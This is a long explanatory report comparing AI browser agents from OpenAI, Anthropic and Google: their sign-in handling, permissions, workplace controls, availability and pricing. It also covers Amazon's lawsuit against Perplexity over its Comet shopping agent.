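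The user opens the sidebar, chooses Work, mentions the two tabs and types the request. If ChatGPT has not used these websites before, it asks for permission separately for the document's site and the organiser's site. It does not ask about a site the user has permanently allowed.

The extension then reads the brief and the form. The model receives the text of the pages, screenshots of them, or both. This can include information it doesn't need. A brief that contains the attendee's name and job title may also contain the event's budget and a colleague's phone number. Anything in the part of the page that ChatGPT reads goes to OpenAI's servers.

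Next, the model matches the details to the fields. "Organisation" on the form may correspond to "Company" in the brief, while a field for dietary requirements may have no match. The model can leave that field blank or ask the user. It may also find the answer in the user's ChatGPT history or connected apps, which Gangwar reports the extension can use to fill in forms. ChatGPT can also use its saved memories in the browser if the user has that setting on. The dentist example relies more on these sources because the request contains none of the patient's details.

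The extension enters the answers one at a time. After each step the model can look at the page again, which it needs to do when a choice makes new fields appear. If OpenAI counts entering a name and email address as a sensitive action, ChatGPT may ask for another confirmation. If the form asks for a file, such as a badge photo, the user must already have turned on a separate Chrome setting that lets the extension open files on the computer.

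ChatGPT should now stop and leave the completed form for the user to check and submit. But the instruction "stop before submitting" doesn't disable the submit button. The extension could still press it if the model misidentified the end of the form, for example on a site where "Continue" both opens the next page and registers the attendee. Some websites also save or check answers as a visitor types, so the organiser may receive an email address before anyone submits the form. Stopping early therefore protects the user well against a wrong registration, but less well against giving a detail to the wrong site.

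### What OpenAI stores

OpenAI says it does not keep "a separate complete record" of what the extension does in Chrome. It stores browser activity that becomes part of the conversation, including page text the model has read, screenshots, summaries and the commands the model issued.

This promise is narrow. In the registration example, the stored conversation could contain the brief, the form, pictures of both and every answer that ChatGPT typed. OpenAI leaves out the rest of the user's browsing, such as tabs that ChatGPT never looked at. That is most of what an occasional user does online, but for someone who hands the extension task after task, the conversations could amount to a fairly detailed record.

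The user's ChatGPT data settings apply to these conversations, including the choice of whether OpenAI may train on them. OpenAI advises against using the extension with secrets or highly sensitive data unless the task requires it and the user is there to review each prompt.

### Rules for workplaces

Digital Matters reports that administrators of ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans can set rules about which sites the extension may use, and that employees and students cannot override them. For other organisations, it recommends Chrome's own management settings, which let an IT department block an extension from particular websites. Its guide, written for nonprofits and associations, gives the donor database, the payment processor and the payroll system as examples of such sites.

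The Chrome setting is useful even to organisations that have OpenAI's site rules, because Chrome enforces it, so it doesn't depend on OpenAI. It applies only to Chrome, so an organisation whose employees also have the extension in Edge or Brave would need a matching rule in those browsers.

ChatGPT can also operate a browser through Computer Use, which controls Chrome from outside, as it would any other program. According to Digital Matters, OpenAI states that its browser site rules do not apply then. A Chrome rule limiting what the extension may do presumably wouldn't help either, since the agent isn't using the extension. An organisation that wants to keep ChatGPT out of its payroll site therefore has to restrict Computer Use as well.

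### Which plans include tab control

OpenAI's October thread ended with the words "Available for all ChatGPT plans". Gangwar took this to include people without a paid subscription. Rijo wrote that anyone could download the extension, but that it was unclear whether tab control worked on every plan.

Tab control is part of Work, and the plans that include Work depend on where it is used. On the web and on phones, Work is for "eligible paid plans", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*. In the desktop app, it has been available on every plan, including the free one, since July, as OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT for your most ambitious work*.

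These statements are compatible if free users can control their tabs by starting the task in the desktop app. This seems the most likely reading, since the extension was designed from the start to work with the app. It is still unclear whether free users also get Work in the Chrome sidebar, because OpenAI could count that as part of either the web or the desktop version. Each plan's usage allowance for Work also limits how much a user can do with tab control. Anthropic is clearer about free users, since Claude in Chrome requires a paid plan.

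### What reviewers found

There is little independent evidence of how well the extension works. TechRadar's *I gave ChatGPT access to my mess of open Chrome tabs* tested the July features on spare-time browsing, deliberately avoiding the office tasks that companies like to demonstrate. The test covered a YouTube video, several open tabs and highlighted text, and the result was "genuinely useful", according to the headline. This is encouraging about ChatGPT's ability to read tabs, but the review did not test whether it could act in them.

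Early coverage of the October upgrade relied mainly on OpenAI's thread, its sample requests and two demonstration videos of 48 and 42 seconds. Videos selected by a company can show that a task is possible, but not how often it fails or how long it takes when a form is badly designed. Speed is a fair concern because Platformer's reviewer found the agent in Atlas slow. OpenAI expected the extension to be faster than Computer Use, but has not published timings or success rates for filling in forms in Chrome.

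## Browsers built into an AI app or run in the cloud

OpenAI's other two successors to Atlas, the built-in browser and the cloud browser, don't use the user's Chrome, so logging in takes more effort than with the extension.

### The browser in the ChatGPT desktop app

Users open the built-in browser from the toolbar of a Work or Codex chat, where they and ChatGPT see the same page. ChatGPT can move between several tabs during one task and download files, which the agent in Atlas could not do at launch. OpenAI also lists autofill, password management and add-ons as features. Together, these make it close to a full browser.

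When a task reaches a login page, ChatGPT can wait while the user signs in. OpenAI tells users to type passwords only into the browser, never into the chat. It also advises them to check which account is active before letting ChatGPT continue, which is sensible for anyone with both a personal and a work account on the same site. If the user is already signed in to the site in Chrome, ChatGPT may suggest switching to the extension.

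Some features are mainly for people who build websites. In annotation mode, the user selects part of a page, such as a button, and attaches a comment about what to change. Voorhees described the version in Codex as a developer's tool, with web pages open next to their code.

The built-in browser runs on more operating systems than Atlas did. OpenAI released it for Macs and Windows in July and added a public preview for Linux on 14 August, according to its release notes. Atlas never got the Windows version its users had waited for, but the built-in browser didn't need a separate one because it is part of an app that already runs on Windows.

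### Signing in to the cloud browser

The cloud browser is for tasks the user wants to hand over and leave. In July it worked only on public websites. It did not accept passwords, and OpenAI warned that a task would stop if a site required a login or a payment. On 25 August the company added a way to sign in, at first for Plus and Pro subscribers.

When ChatGPT reaches a login page, it pauses while a second AI model checks the page for signs of phishing. ChatGPT then shows the user a form, along with the website's address and a preview of the login page. The user enters a username and password, and a security code if the site asks for one. The form sends these details directly to the remote browser without showing them to the model, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT does not store the username or password. After the login succeeds, ChatGPT continues in the signed-in session.

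This protects the password, but it doesn't limit what ChatGPT can do in the account afterwards. As Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out, the session cookie remains on a computer at OpenAI. ChatGPT can use the session for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it in ChatGPT's settings.

As in the extension, ChatGPT asks by default before it visits a new website. Users can instead choose "Auto approve", in which ChatGPT reviews each address and asks only if one seems unsafe, or "Always allow", which OpenAI does not recommend. Neither setting turns off the separate confirmations for bookings and payments. ChatGPT, not the user, decides when a task needs the cloud browser, and it may use a connected app instead if one can do the job directly.

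The day after the sign-in feature appeared, MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reported mixed results. The reviewer could not get the feature to work in Safari on a Mac. Some websites refused the login. At other times, ChatGPT asked the reviewer to take over, but the controls froze or the login panel never appeared. The feature worked better on an iPhone. Logging in to a site with a simple username and password worked, but Apple's dashboard for affiliate links showed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, which the reviewer had to solve by hand. ChatGPT then collected and analysed the data as asked. Both sessions were later available from the Mac.

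This was one person's experience on the first day, and OpenAI may have fixed the frozen controls since then. The company has less influence over websites that refuse the login.

### Site tools and the WebMCP standard

Suppose a user wants three packets of coffee in a shopping cart. An agent that works by clicking and typing has to find the product, locate the quantity box, type a 3 and press a button, and an unusual layout can cause an error at any of these steps. With site tools, the shop could provide a function that takes a product and a number and adds the items to the cart. The agent would call that function once, and the shop's own code would update the cart.

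On 31 August, OpenAI introduced site tools, which use WebMCP, a proposed web standard that lets websites offer functions to AI agents. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, an arrow appears in the address bar when a page has tools. Selecting the arrow shows what each tool does and whether it only reads information or also makes changes. ChatGPT finds a suitable tool by itself and uses it in the user's signed-in session. OpenAI's examples include editing a shared whiteboard, exploring a dashboard and building a travel itinerary.

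A site tool can do things that have no visible button on the page, and OpenAI warns that this brings new risks of prompt injection and data theft. ChatGPT therefore reviews each call, including the information it would send, before making it. It also asks for the user's approval immediately before sharing sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the website. If a tool requests information from outside the page, ChatGPT asks the user to verify the request.

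Site tools are the clearest example of something OpenAI's own browser could do and its Chrome extension could not. OpenAI wrote in the launch note that they were available in the built-in browser, "not through the Chrome extension", and its help page still listed this limit in early September. This is probably still true. OpenAI announced no change in its release notes up to 30 October, but it also left out the October upgrade to the extension, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence.

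OpenAI gave no reason for the restriction. It can support a proposed standard in its own browser whenever it likes, while in Chrome it depends on what Google allows extensions to do. But it may simply have started with the browser that was easier to change. The advantage also depends on how many websites offer tools, because ChatGPT goes back to clicking and typing on the rest.

### Anthropic's two changes in August

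On 12 August, Anthropic turned the side panel of Claude in Chrome into a Cowork session. The panel now has a shared history, the user's skills, which are reusable instructions for particular kinds of work, and connectors, which link Claude directly to other services. The extension still can't open files on the computer, so Anthropic suggests starting a task in Chrome and adding the files later in the desktop app. The new panel came first to the Max and Team plans, with Pro to follow over the next few weeks.

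On 26 August Anthropic added a built-in browser to its desktop app. It opens in a side panel when a Cowork task needs a website. Anthropic describes it as Claude's browser rather than the user's. The user can sign in to sites in the panel or import logins.

The first time the browser opens, it offers to copy cookies from another browser. The user picks the browser and then the individual sites, and each of those sites should open already signed in. On a Mac, this works with Chrome, Edge and Firefox, and Anthropic has since added Brave and Chromium, but not Safari. On Windows it works only with Firefox, so people who use Chrome there have to sign in to each site by hand.

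At launch, Anthropic left banking, email and single sign-on sites out of the import unless the user chose to include them. Single sign-on, which is common in workplaces, lets one login open many services, so a copied session can give access to far more than one website. By late November, Anthropic's help page said that every site in the list "starts selected". The page says that banking, email and sign-in sites have labels and appear at the top, but users now have to deselect them. Someone who clicks through the import without reading the list could copy their bank session, which they would not have done in August. This default is odd because the same page strongly advises against using the browser for financial accounts.

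Users choose between the two browsers under "Preferred browser" in the Cowork settings. The setting stays on the extension for people who already used it. If the preferred browser isn't available, Claude tells the user and continues in the other one. It asks first only if the user requested a particular browser by name. Claude might therefore continue in Chrome even for someone who prefers the built-in browser because it keeps Claude away from their everyday accounts. This could happen if they also have the extension and start a task from their phone while the desktop app is closed.

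Company administrators can allow either browser, both or neither. According to Anthropic's guide for administrators, one list of allowed and blocked sites covers both browsers. Administrators can also turn off cookie import, but cookies that employees have already imported stay until they expire or the employee clears them. If an organisation has turned on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy, both browsers stay off until an owner enables them, and in some configurations the built-in browser isn't available at all. The automated safety checks can access the latest screenshot of a page, and Anthropic can keep a copy of it.

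### Did Anthropic move the other way?

With Anthropic's new browser, Cowork can do many web tasks without Chrome, as Gizmodo reported in *Anthropic Is Quietly Cutting Google Out of the Equation*. However, Anthropic's announcement recommends the Chrome extension for any page the user already has open, and for working through an inbox or updating customer records. Some of the coverage still treated the browser as a break with Google, or as the reverse of what OpenAI had done. Gizmodo wrote that the announcement "took direct aim at Google", but supported this with weak evidence, quoting Anthropic's explanation that Cowork had previously needed the extension to use the web.

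eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks* (2026) argued that Anthropic had drawn "the opposite lesson" from the failure of Atlas. Instead of asking people to abandon their everyday browser, it had put one inside an app they already used. That is a fair contrast with Atlas, but OpenAI had made the same change seven weeks earlier, when it put a browser in the ChatGPT desktop app. On this point the two companies seem to have drawn the same lesson.

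Anthropic also kept promoting the extension after August. When Anthropic announced the side panel, the extension was off by default for companies on the Enterprise plan. By late November, according to Anthropic's guide, it was on by default unless a company had already disabled it. Anthropic would be unlikely to make that change if it were trying to move away from Chrome.

OpenAI and Anthropic ended up with similar products, and the biggest remaining difference is OpenAI's cloud browser. The claim that Anthropic moved in the opposite direction still has some basis. OpenAI closed a standalone browser and told some of its users to go to Chrome, while Anthropic had offered only an extension and then moved some of the work out of Chrome.

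### Collecting invoices from a vendor portal

Anthropic's example of a good task for the built-in browser is collecting a month's invoices from a vendor portal, a supplier's website where customers can see their orders and bills. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had used almost the same task to advertise the extension. The task suits both the built-in browser and the extension, so it is a good way to compare what each one needs.

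To use the built-in browser, the user has to keep the Claude desktop app open and the computer online, and give Claude access to the portal by importing the portal's cookies or signing in through the side panel. Claude asks for permission before it first acts on the portal. It can then find the right month, open each invoice, and copy the amounts and dates into a spreadsheet. The user can do other work in the meantime, and later ask Claude to compare the results with last month's budget. If the portal's session hasn't expired by the next month, the user won't need to sign in again.

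Single sign-on can complicate this. If the user imports only the portal's cookies, Claude may be able to work there until the session ends. The portal then redirects the browser to the employer's login page, where Claude isn't signed in unless the user imported that page's cookies too. The user can sign in again by hand, or give Claude a login that probably gives access to much more than the portal.

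In ChatGPT's cloud browser, the user can start the same task from a phone while their computer is off. The cloud browser cannot use their Chrome session, so they have to be available to log in when ChatGPT reaches the login page, and perhaps to enter a security code, but can leave after that. One of OpenAI's examples is a more ambitious version of the task, in which ChatGPT reconciles invoices and updates the user's accounting software. That would take a second login if the accounting software has no direct connection to ChatGPT.

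The portal might also block the cloud browser, or show it a CAPTCHA that the user has to solve. Some companies limit their internal websites to the office network, which a browser on OpenAI's servers usually can't reach. This shouldn't affect a supplier's portal that is open to customers everywhere, but it could prevent the browser from using an internal system for approving payments.

The extension needs the least setup because the user is probably already signed in to the portal. If the invoices come from ten suppliers, that saves up to ten logins. The drawback is that Claude works in the same browser where the user has their email and everything else open.

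### How websites recognise an agent

Site tools are for websites whose owners welcome agents. Other owners want to block agents, and where the browser runs affects how easily they can.

A website can check for several signs that an AI agent is using the browser. Each browser sends a user-agent string, a line of text that normally gives the browser's name and version, and an AI company can use it to disclose that an agent is browsing. The website also receives the visitor's internet address, which may belong to a data centre instead of a home or an office. It can also check for behaviour unusual in a person, such as very fast or regular clicking.

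A cloud browser is the easiest kind for websites to recognise because its requests come from the AI company's computers. OpenAI publishes instructions for website operators who want to allow its cloud browser, and says that each website "ultimately decides" whether to do so.

An agent in an extension is harder to recognise because it uses the customer's Chrome, cookies and internet connection, though its behaviour may still reveal it. HUMAN Security, a bot-detection company, counted visits by Claude's Chrome extension. A built-in browser also uses the customer's internet connection, but the AI company controls its user-agent string and can choose whether to identify the agent there.

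### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Amazon has tried both legal action and technical barriers against Comet, Perplexity's standalone browser, whose agent can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, recounts that Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet came out that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. The dispute centred on Perplexity's decision not to identify the agent in the user-agent string, because identifying it would have let Amazon block it.

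According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon says in its complaint that it put up a barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the user-agent string to do this.

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the agent from using Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, soon put the order on hold and then cancelled it on 4 August.

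The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the agent shops. Comet runs on the customer's computer. Its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, but only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. Writing for the court, Smith concluded that the customer accesses Amazon and uses the agent as a tool. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, also connects the outcome to the user's browser sending the requests. Smith added that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for using such a browser.

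The ruling covers only the preliminary injunction, the facts then before the court, and the meaning of "access" in the two hacking laws. The court did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, and it noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet's agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon says Perplexity's own servers contradicted what Perplexity had told the judges. That could matter a great deal, because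 the ruling relied on Perplexity's servers having no direct contact with Amazon's.

Amazon had also just started blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a pop-up that began "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could not see passwords, and OpenAI says much the same of its own sign-in form. Constantin notes that in both disputes Amazon was now relying on contract law more than hacking law. Amazon could block Muse without a court's permission, as long as it could recognise the agent.

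The appeals court's reasoning seems to favour extensions and built-in browsers, because they also run on the user's computer. Smith discussed an earlier case about BrandTotal, a company whose extension recorded data that Facebook had already sent to its users. A district court had declined to treat this as hacking. Smith acknowledged that Comet's agent does more than record data, but Perplexity still won this appeal.

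A company that runs a cloud browser might have a weaker defence, because its own computers contact the website. In an older case, the Ninth Circuit ruled against Power Ventures, a company that gathered people's social media contacts on a single page. The court held it liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, even though its users had consented. OpenAI is less likely to face the same liability if it lets websites refuse its cloud browser, but then the user has to finish the task in another browser.

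## Gemini in Chrome, the browser owner's assistant

Gemini in Chrome, Google's own assistant, answers questions about the user's open tabs and carries out tasks in them, much as OpenAI's extension does. As with Atlas, one company makes both the assistant and the browser, but Google didn't have to persuade people to switch browsers because they were already using Chrome.

Google introduced Gemini in Chrome in May 2025 and opened it in September to all US users of Chrome on Windows and Mac with their language set to English (9to5Google, 2025). On 28 January 2026, Google added auto browse, which lets Gemini carry out multi-step tasks. *Google steers Chrome users to Gemini for product details and reviews* (Rijo, 2026) links auto browse to Gemini's UK launch in July, but 9to5Google (2026) had covered its release in January.

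### Reading pages and carrying out tasks

Users open Gemini with a button at the top of Chrome, and it appears in a panel beside the page. They have to opt in the first time. After that, opening the panel shares the current tab by default, according to Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome*. On a computer, users can share up to ten open tabs, and Chrome puts a glowing line under each tab Gemini is using.

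Sharing the current tab by default is convenient for someone with a question about that page. It is less welcome when someone viewing medical results opens the panel to ask about something else. Users can remove the tab from the chat or turn off automatic sharing in Chrome's settings.

Gemini's typical reading tasks are summarising an article and comparing products. Rijo describes a guide that Google published in November, which gives the example of asking Gemini to summarise the reviews on a shop's page for a sleeping bag. Gemini can also alter an image from a web page, and adults can talk to it instead of typing.

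In auto browse, the user describes a task and Gemini presents a plan. The user checks it and clicks "Start Task". Gemini then chooses which websites to use and works in a tab marked with an icon. The user can take over at any point, do a step by hand and give the task back.

Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists steps that Gemini may leave to the user, including completing a payment, accepting terms of service and creating an account. Gemini should also ask for confirmation before it sends a message, submits a form or schedules an event. Google still holds the user responsible for anything Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases.

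One of Google's sample requests in January was to fill in a team registration form with the names and positions from a roster. This is nearly the same task as OpenAI's event brief example, in which the user told ChatGPT to stop before submitting. Google says only that Gemini "aims to" ask before it submits a form, so a cautious user might want to give Gemini the same instruction.

Google's *The new era of browsing* gives other examples, such as comparing hotel and flight costs across several dates, collecting tax documents and filing expense reports. In a more elaborate example, Gemini looks at a photo of a party, finds similar decorations on the shopping site Etsy and adds them to the cart, staying within a $75 budget.

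*Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026) gives an example from Jacob Bank, a vice president of product at Google, who used auto browse to fill in a school lottery form of more than ten pages. A form that long is a reasonable test of an agent, but one success reported by an executive at the company that sells the product doesn't show how often auto browse fails.

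McNeal also calls auto browse "a cloud-based tool", which could mislead readers. The AI model runs on Google's servers, but Gemini works in tabs in the user's Chrome. Auto browse is therefore more like the ChatGPT extension than ChatGPT's cloud browser.

### Countries, devices and prices

Many more people can ask Gemini about a page than can have it carry out a task. Gemini in Chrome itself doesn't require a paid plan. In May, Google's guide for administrators listed 54 countries and territories where it was available, and by August Google's help page listed more than 180. The longer list includes the UK. *Google brings Gemini in Chrome to UK users* (Moon, 2026) reported the launch there on 14 July.

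The list of places where Gemini in Chrome is available includes Antarctica but no member state of the European Union. Google doesn't give a reason on its help page, and language doesn't explain the gap, because Gemini in Chrome already supports French, German, Polish and many other EU languages. If the list hasn't changed since August, a Chrome user in Berlin who wants an assistant beside the page has to get one from another company.

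Auto browse is available only to subscribers in the US and India. Kanchwala reports in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* that it reached India in October, on computers and Android phones. Until December, subscribers in both countries needed AI Pro or AI Ultra. On 3 December, Google announced that it was extending auto browse to AI Plus, its cheapest AI subscription.

This lowers the price considerably. AI Plus has cost $5 a month in the US since June, when Google cut it from $8 (Schenck, *Google's most affordable AI plan just got much more tempting*, 2026). AI Pro costs $19.99 (The Decoder, *Google overhauls its AI subscriptions at I/O 2026 with three tiers*, 2026). AI Ultra comes in two versions, at $100 and $200 a month (Google, 2026).

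Before the December change, Google allowed AI Pro subscribers 20 auto browse tasks a day and AI Ultra subscribers 200. The AI Plus limit is presumably no higher than 20, which would still be plenty for someone who only wants help with an occasional form. ChatGPT's tab control may not require a paid plan.

Gemini in Chrome runs on Macs, Windows PCs, Chromebook Plus laptops and phones. On 18 August, Sood (2026) reported in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* that it was rolling out to Android users across the US, with auto browse for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers. McNeal dates auto browse on Android to May, which may refer to an earlier stage of the release. Gemini in Chrome doesn't offer auto browse on iPhones or iPads.

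### Gemini and the ChatGPT extension compared

When OpenAI added new reading features to Side Chat in July, Tom's Guide called them "almost identical" to Gemini in Chrome, apart from the AI model. It was comparing features, not the quality of the answers. The two companies' documentation supports the comparison for reading tabs, but the assistants differ more in what they can access.

| Function | Gemini in Chrome | ChatGPT extension |
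| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading several tabs | Up to ten open tabs, with the current one shared by default | Open tabs that the user refers to |
| Acting in tabs | Auto browse, for subscribers in the US and India | Work mode, advertised for all plans |
| Saved passwords | Can sign in through Google Password Manager, with permission | No access to those saved in Chrome |
| Browsing history | No separate permission in Gemini's settings | Can search it, but must ask each time |
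| Email and calendar | Connects to Gmail and Google Calendar | Connects to several services through ChatGPT |
| Memory | Can draw on past conversations if the user opts in | Can use ChatGPT's saved memories if the user has them on |
| Administrator controls | On, off, or limited to certain sites | Site rules on Enterprise and Edu plans |

By default, ChatGPT asks for permission to use each new website, while Gemini presents a plan for the whole task and then picks the sites. With a plan, the user makes one decision and can see what the task is for. Site approvals interrupt more often, but they let the user allow one site and refuse another. Google warns that Gemini may share personal information with the sites it chooses, so users should consider that when reading the plan.

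Gemini's clearest advantage is probably its ability to use saved passwords. With the user's permission, Gemini can sign in to websites through Google Password Manager, which stores Chrome users' passwords, without seeing the passwords itself. The user can later withdraw this permission for individual sites. For example, if someone wants receipts from five online shops but has been signed out of three, Gemini could sign in to those three if their passwords are saved, whereas ChatGPT would probably have to stop at each one and wait for the user.

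Browsing history is harder to compare. Gemini's settings have permissions for precise location, the microphone, tab sharing and auto browse, but none for history, so it is unclear how much Gemini uses it. In Chrome's history, an icon marks the sites that Gemini visited, which helps users check what it did while they were doing something else.

Gemini is particularly convenient for people who use Google's other products. Google's *Get started with Gemini in Chrome* mentions connections to Gmail, Calendar and Drive. In one of the company's examples, a user going to a conference asks Gemini to find the email with the event details, recommend flights using Google Flights, and draft a message telling colleagues the user's arrival time. If the user shares a Google Docs tab, Gemini may read the whole document directly from the user's account, including parts that aren't available within the tab.

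ChatGPT can connect to email and calendars too. On 27 October OpenAI added support for Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar on all ChatGPT plans, and ChatGPT can also work in Gmail through a Chrome tab. Gemini's advantage here comes more from Google owning Gmail and Docs than from it owning Chrome, since Google could offer much the same connections in an app outside the browser.

The assistant a person has used longer may be the better one for memory. Google's version depends on Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that can use past conversations and connected Google apps. In January, Google promised to bring it to Chrome within months. Li (2026) reported in *Google Chrome rolling out ‘Suggested by Gemini’ autofill* that by 28 October Chrome was using it to fill in forms. However good the feature is, Gemini may have little stored about someone who has talked to ChatGPT for years.

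Google and OpenAI both let agents use Chrome from outside the side panel. In July, Google began letting Gemini Spark, an agent that can work for the user around the clock, use Chrome, starting in the US. 9to5Google reports that Google's examples included scheduling viewings for apartments the user has saved. ChatGPT users can similarly start a task in the desktop app and have ChatGPT work on it in Chrome. The ChatGPT extension also works outside Chrome, which could matter to someone who uses Chrome at home and Edge at work.

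For companies, the biggest practical difference may be that Gemini in Chrome is on by default, while the ChatGPT extension has to be installed. Google (2026) announced in March that it would turn Gemini in Chrome on for organisations that use Google Workspace, its office software, unless they had already disabled the relevant settings. Administrators can turn it off for everyone or for particular departments and groups. A company that makes no decision may therefore end up with Gemini but not ChatGPT.

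Google's *Gemini in Chrome* describes separate rules for auto browse, including lists of allowed and blocked websites. In May, however, the guide said auto browse wasn't available for accounts managed by an organisation, so the rules had little effect then. Besides its site rules for the extension, OpenAI offers controls over the services employees can connect to ChatGPT, as its *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains.

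### What being built in means

Because Google builds Gemini into Chrome, users don't have to install it, it has a place in the browser's own interface, it can use functions that extensions can't, and Google can update it together with the browser. An extension can match some of these advantages.

To start using Gemini, someone in a supported country signs in to Chrome, clicks the Gemini button and opts in. A ChatGPT user first has to find the extension in the Chrome Web Store and accept its permissions, and some tasks also need the desktop app. This takes a few minutes, which is a small obstacle for a committed ChatGPT user but may put off someone who is mildly curious. OpenAI can't remove the installation step for the general public, but a workplace administrator can have Chrome install an extension on every employee's computer.

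An extension can nearly match Gemini's place in the interface. It can have a side panel that stays open while the user browses, as Anthropic's does. It can also have keyboard shortcuts and a toolbar button, although Chrome usually keeps a new extension's button in a menu until the user pins it.

Gemini can appear in a few places that extensions can't. Chrome can use a glowing line to mark a tab that Gemini is using, and can put Gemini in the Mac menu bar or the Windows system tray. OpenAI's desktop app partly makes up for the extension's absence from the menu bar and tray. Neither difference is likely to matter much to people who have already chosen ChatGPT, but Gemini's button is also visible to people who haven't chosen an assistant.

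Chrome's permissions let extensions do most of what an agent needs to do, but extensions can't access the passwords in Google Password Manager. An extension can store its own passwords, as 1Password's does, so OpenAI could offer a similar sign-in feature. Users would then have to move their passwords to it or connect another password manager.

Chrome also keeps extensions out of its settings pages and the Chrome Web Store, but few people need an agent there. Chrome's ordinary phone versions don't support extensions, which is a much greater limitation. On an Android phone, people can ask Gemini about a page in Chrome, but to ask ChatGPT they have to use its app or website.

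Shopping may become another exception. Google announced in January that Chrome would support the Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard for letting AI agents buy things. Google developed it with companies including Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair and Target. OpenAI could use the standard too, but Google can build support for it directly into the browser, while an extension has to work with what Chrome makes available.

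Updates give Google a smaller advantage than it might seem, because Chrome also updates extensions automatically. OpenAI can publish a new version of its extension without waiting for a new version of Chrome, subject to Google's review. But it can't change the browser itself. For the autofill that Li describes, Google had to connect Gemini to Chrome's own form-filling. OpenAI could have done something similar in Atlas, but in Chrome it has to build its own way of filling in forms.

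### Chrome's reach and the number of users

Building an assistant into a browser is more valuable the more people use that browser. The web analytics company Statcounter has for years put Chrome at roughly two thirds of page views worldwide, far ahead of Apple's Safari. Statcounter counts page views, not users, on websites that carry its tracking code, so people who open more pages have more influence on the figure.

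Chrome's share also overstates the reach of both assistants. It includes Chrome on phones, where the ChatGPT extension isn't available, and Chrome in the EU, where Gemini wasn't available as of August. Auto browse reaches a much smaller group, since it requires a subscription and works in only two countries. So for now, Google's advantage is larger for answering questions about pages than for carrying out tasks.

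The ChatGPT extension had seven million users in October. That was a lot for an extension that began in May, but very few compared with the number of people who use Chrome.

Gemini comes with Chrome, so an install count would mean little. Google could report how many people have opted in or how many use auto browse each week, but its pages about Gemini in Chrome give neither number. Those figures would still be hard to compare with OpenAI's seven million, since opting in takes less effort than installing an extension.

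Neither kind of number measures which assistant people prefer. Someone might use Gemini because the button was there and never learn that ChatGPT has an extension. Someone else might install the extension because they already pay for ChatGPT, without having tried Gemini. Others prefer ChatGPT but use it in an ordinary tab, so they don't appear in the extension's count. A more informative measure would be which one people choose when they have both and either could do the task.

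## The risks and benefits of depending on Google's browser

The Chrome extension lets OpenAI reach people without asking them to change browsers, but Google decides what the extension may do. OpenAI therefore depends on a company that offers a competing assistant in the same window.

One argument for depending on Chrome is that people already use it and rarely switch browsers. An extension can help them in the browser where they are already signed in to their accounts. Google also pays to maintain Chrome and fix its security flaws. If all of this holds, an extension gives OpenAI much of what it wanted from Atlas at a fraction of the cost.

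The risk of depending on Chrome is that Google controls what extensions can do. It writes the rules for them, reviews their updates, and can change or withdraw the functions they use. Google also has a reason to use this control in ways that hurt OpenAI, because its own assistant, Gemini, competes with ChatGPT.

OpenAI could be gaining a lot from Chrome today and still be exposed to a decision Google makes next year.

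### What OpenAI gains from Chrome

Chrome is by far the most widely used browser, and the claim that people rarely switch browsers has good support. When Atlas came out, Swartz, in *OpenAI Launches Atlas Browser, Challenging Google’s Search Dominance*, quoted a software engineer who called it "a tall order" to ask people to move to a new browser. OpenAI's James Sun conceded much the same when Atlas closed.

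People do sometimes switch browsers, though. According to the TechCrunch article republished by BusinessGhana, Chrome won its users because it was fast and because they wanted to start from a Google search. HUMAN Security also measured more agent traffic from Perplexity's Comet browser than from any other product. The people most interested in agents may be the most willing to try a new browser, and they are also the most likely early customers for an agent. The claim that people won't switch is therefore less safe for them than for the general public.

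The signed-in sessions are probably the extension's greatest benefit, but only for people who install it. Swartz puts Chrome's users, including those on phones, at about three billion. The extension had seven million users in October, roughly 0.2% of that total. Chrome gives OpenAI the opportunity to reach the rest, but OpenAI still has to persuade them to install the extension.

The move reduces OpenAI's maintenance work less than it seems to. OpenAI no longer has to repair the tab groups and bookmark bars of a standalone browser, but its built-in browser still needs security fixes. OpenAI also has to keep up with changes to Chrome. For example, Chrome 145 changed how one of the commands for closing an extension's side panel works, according to Google's *chrome.sidePanel* documentation. The change was trivial, but every extension that relied on the old behaviour had to adapt.

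### What Google's rules allow

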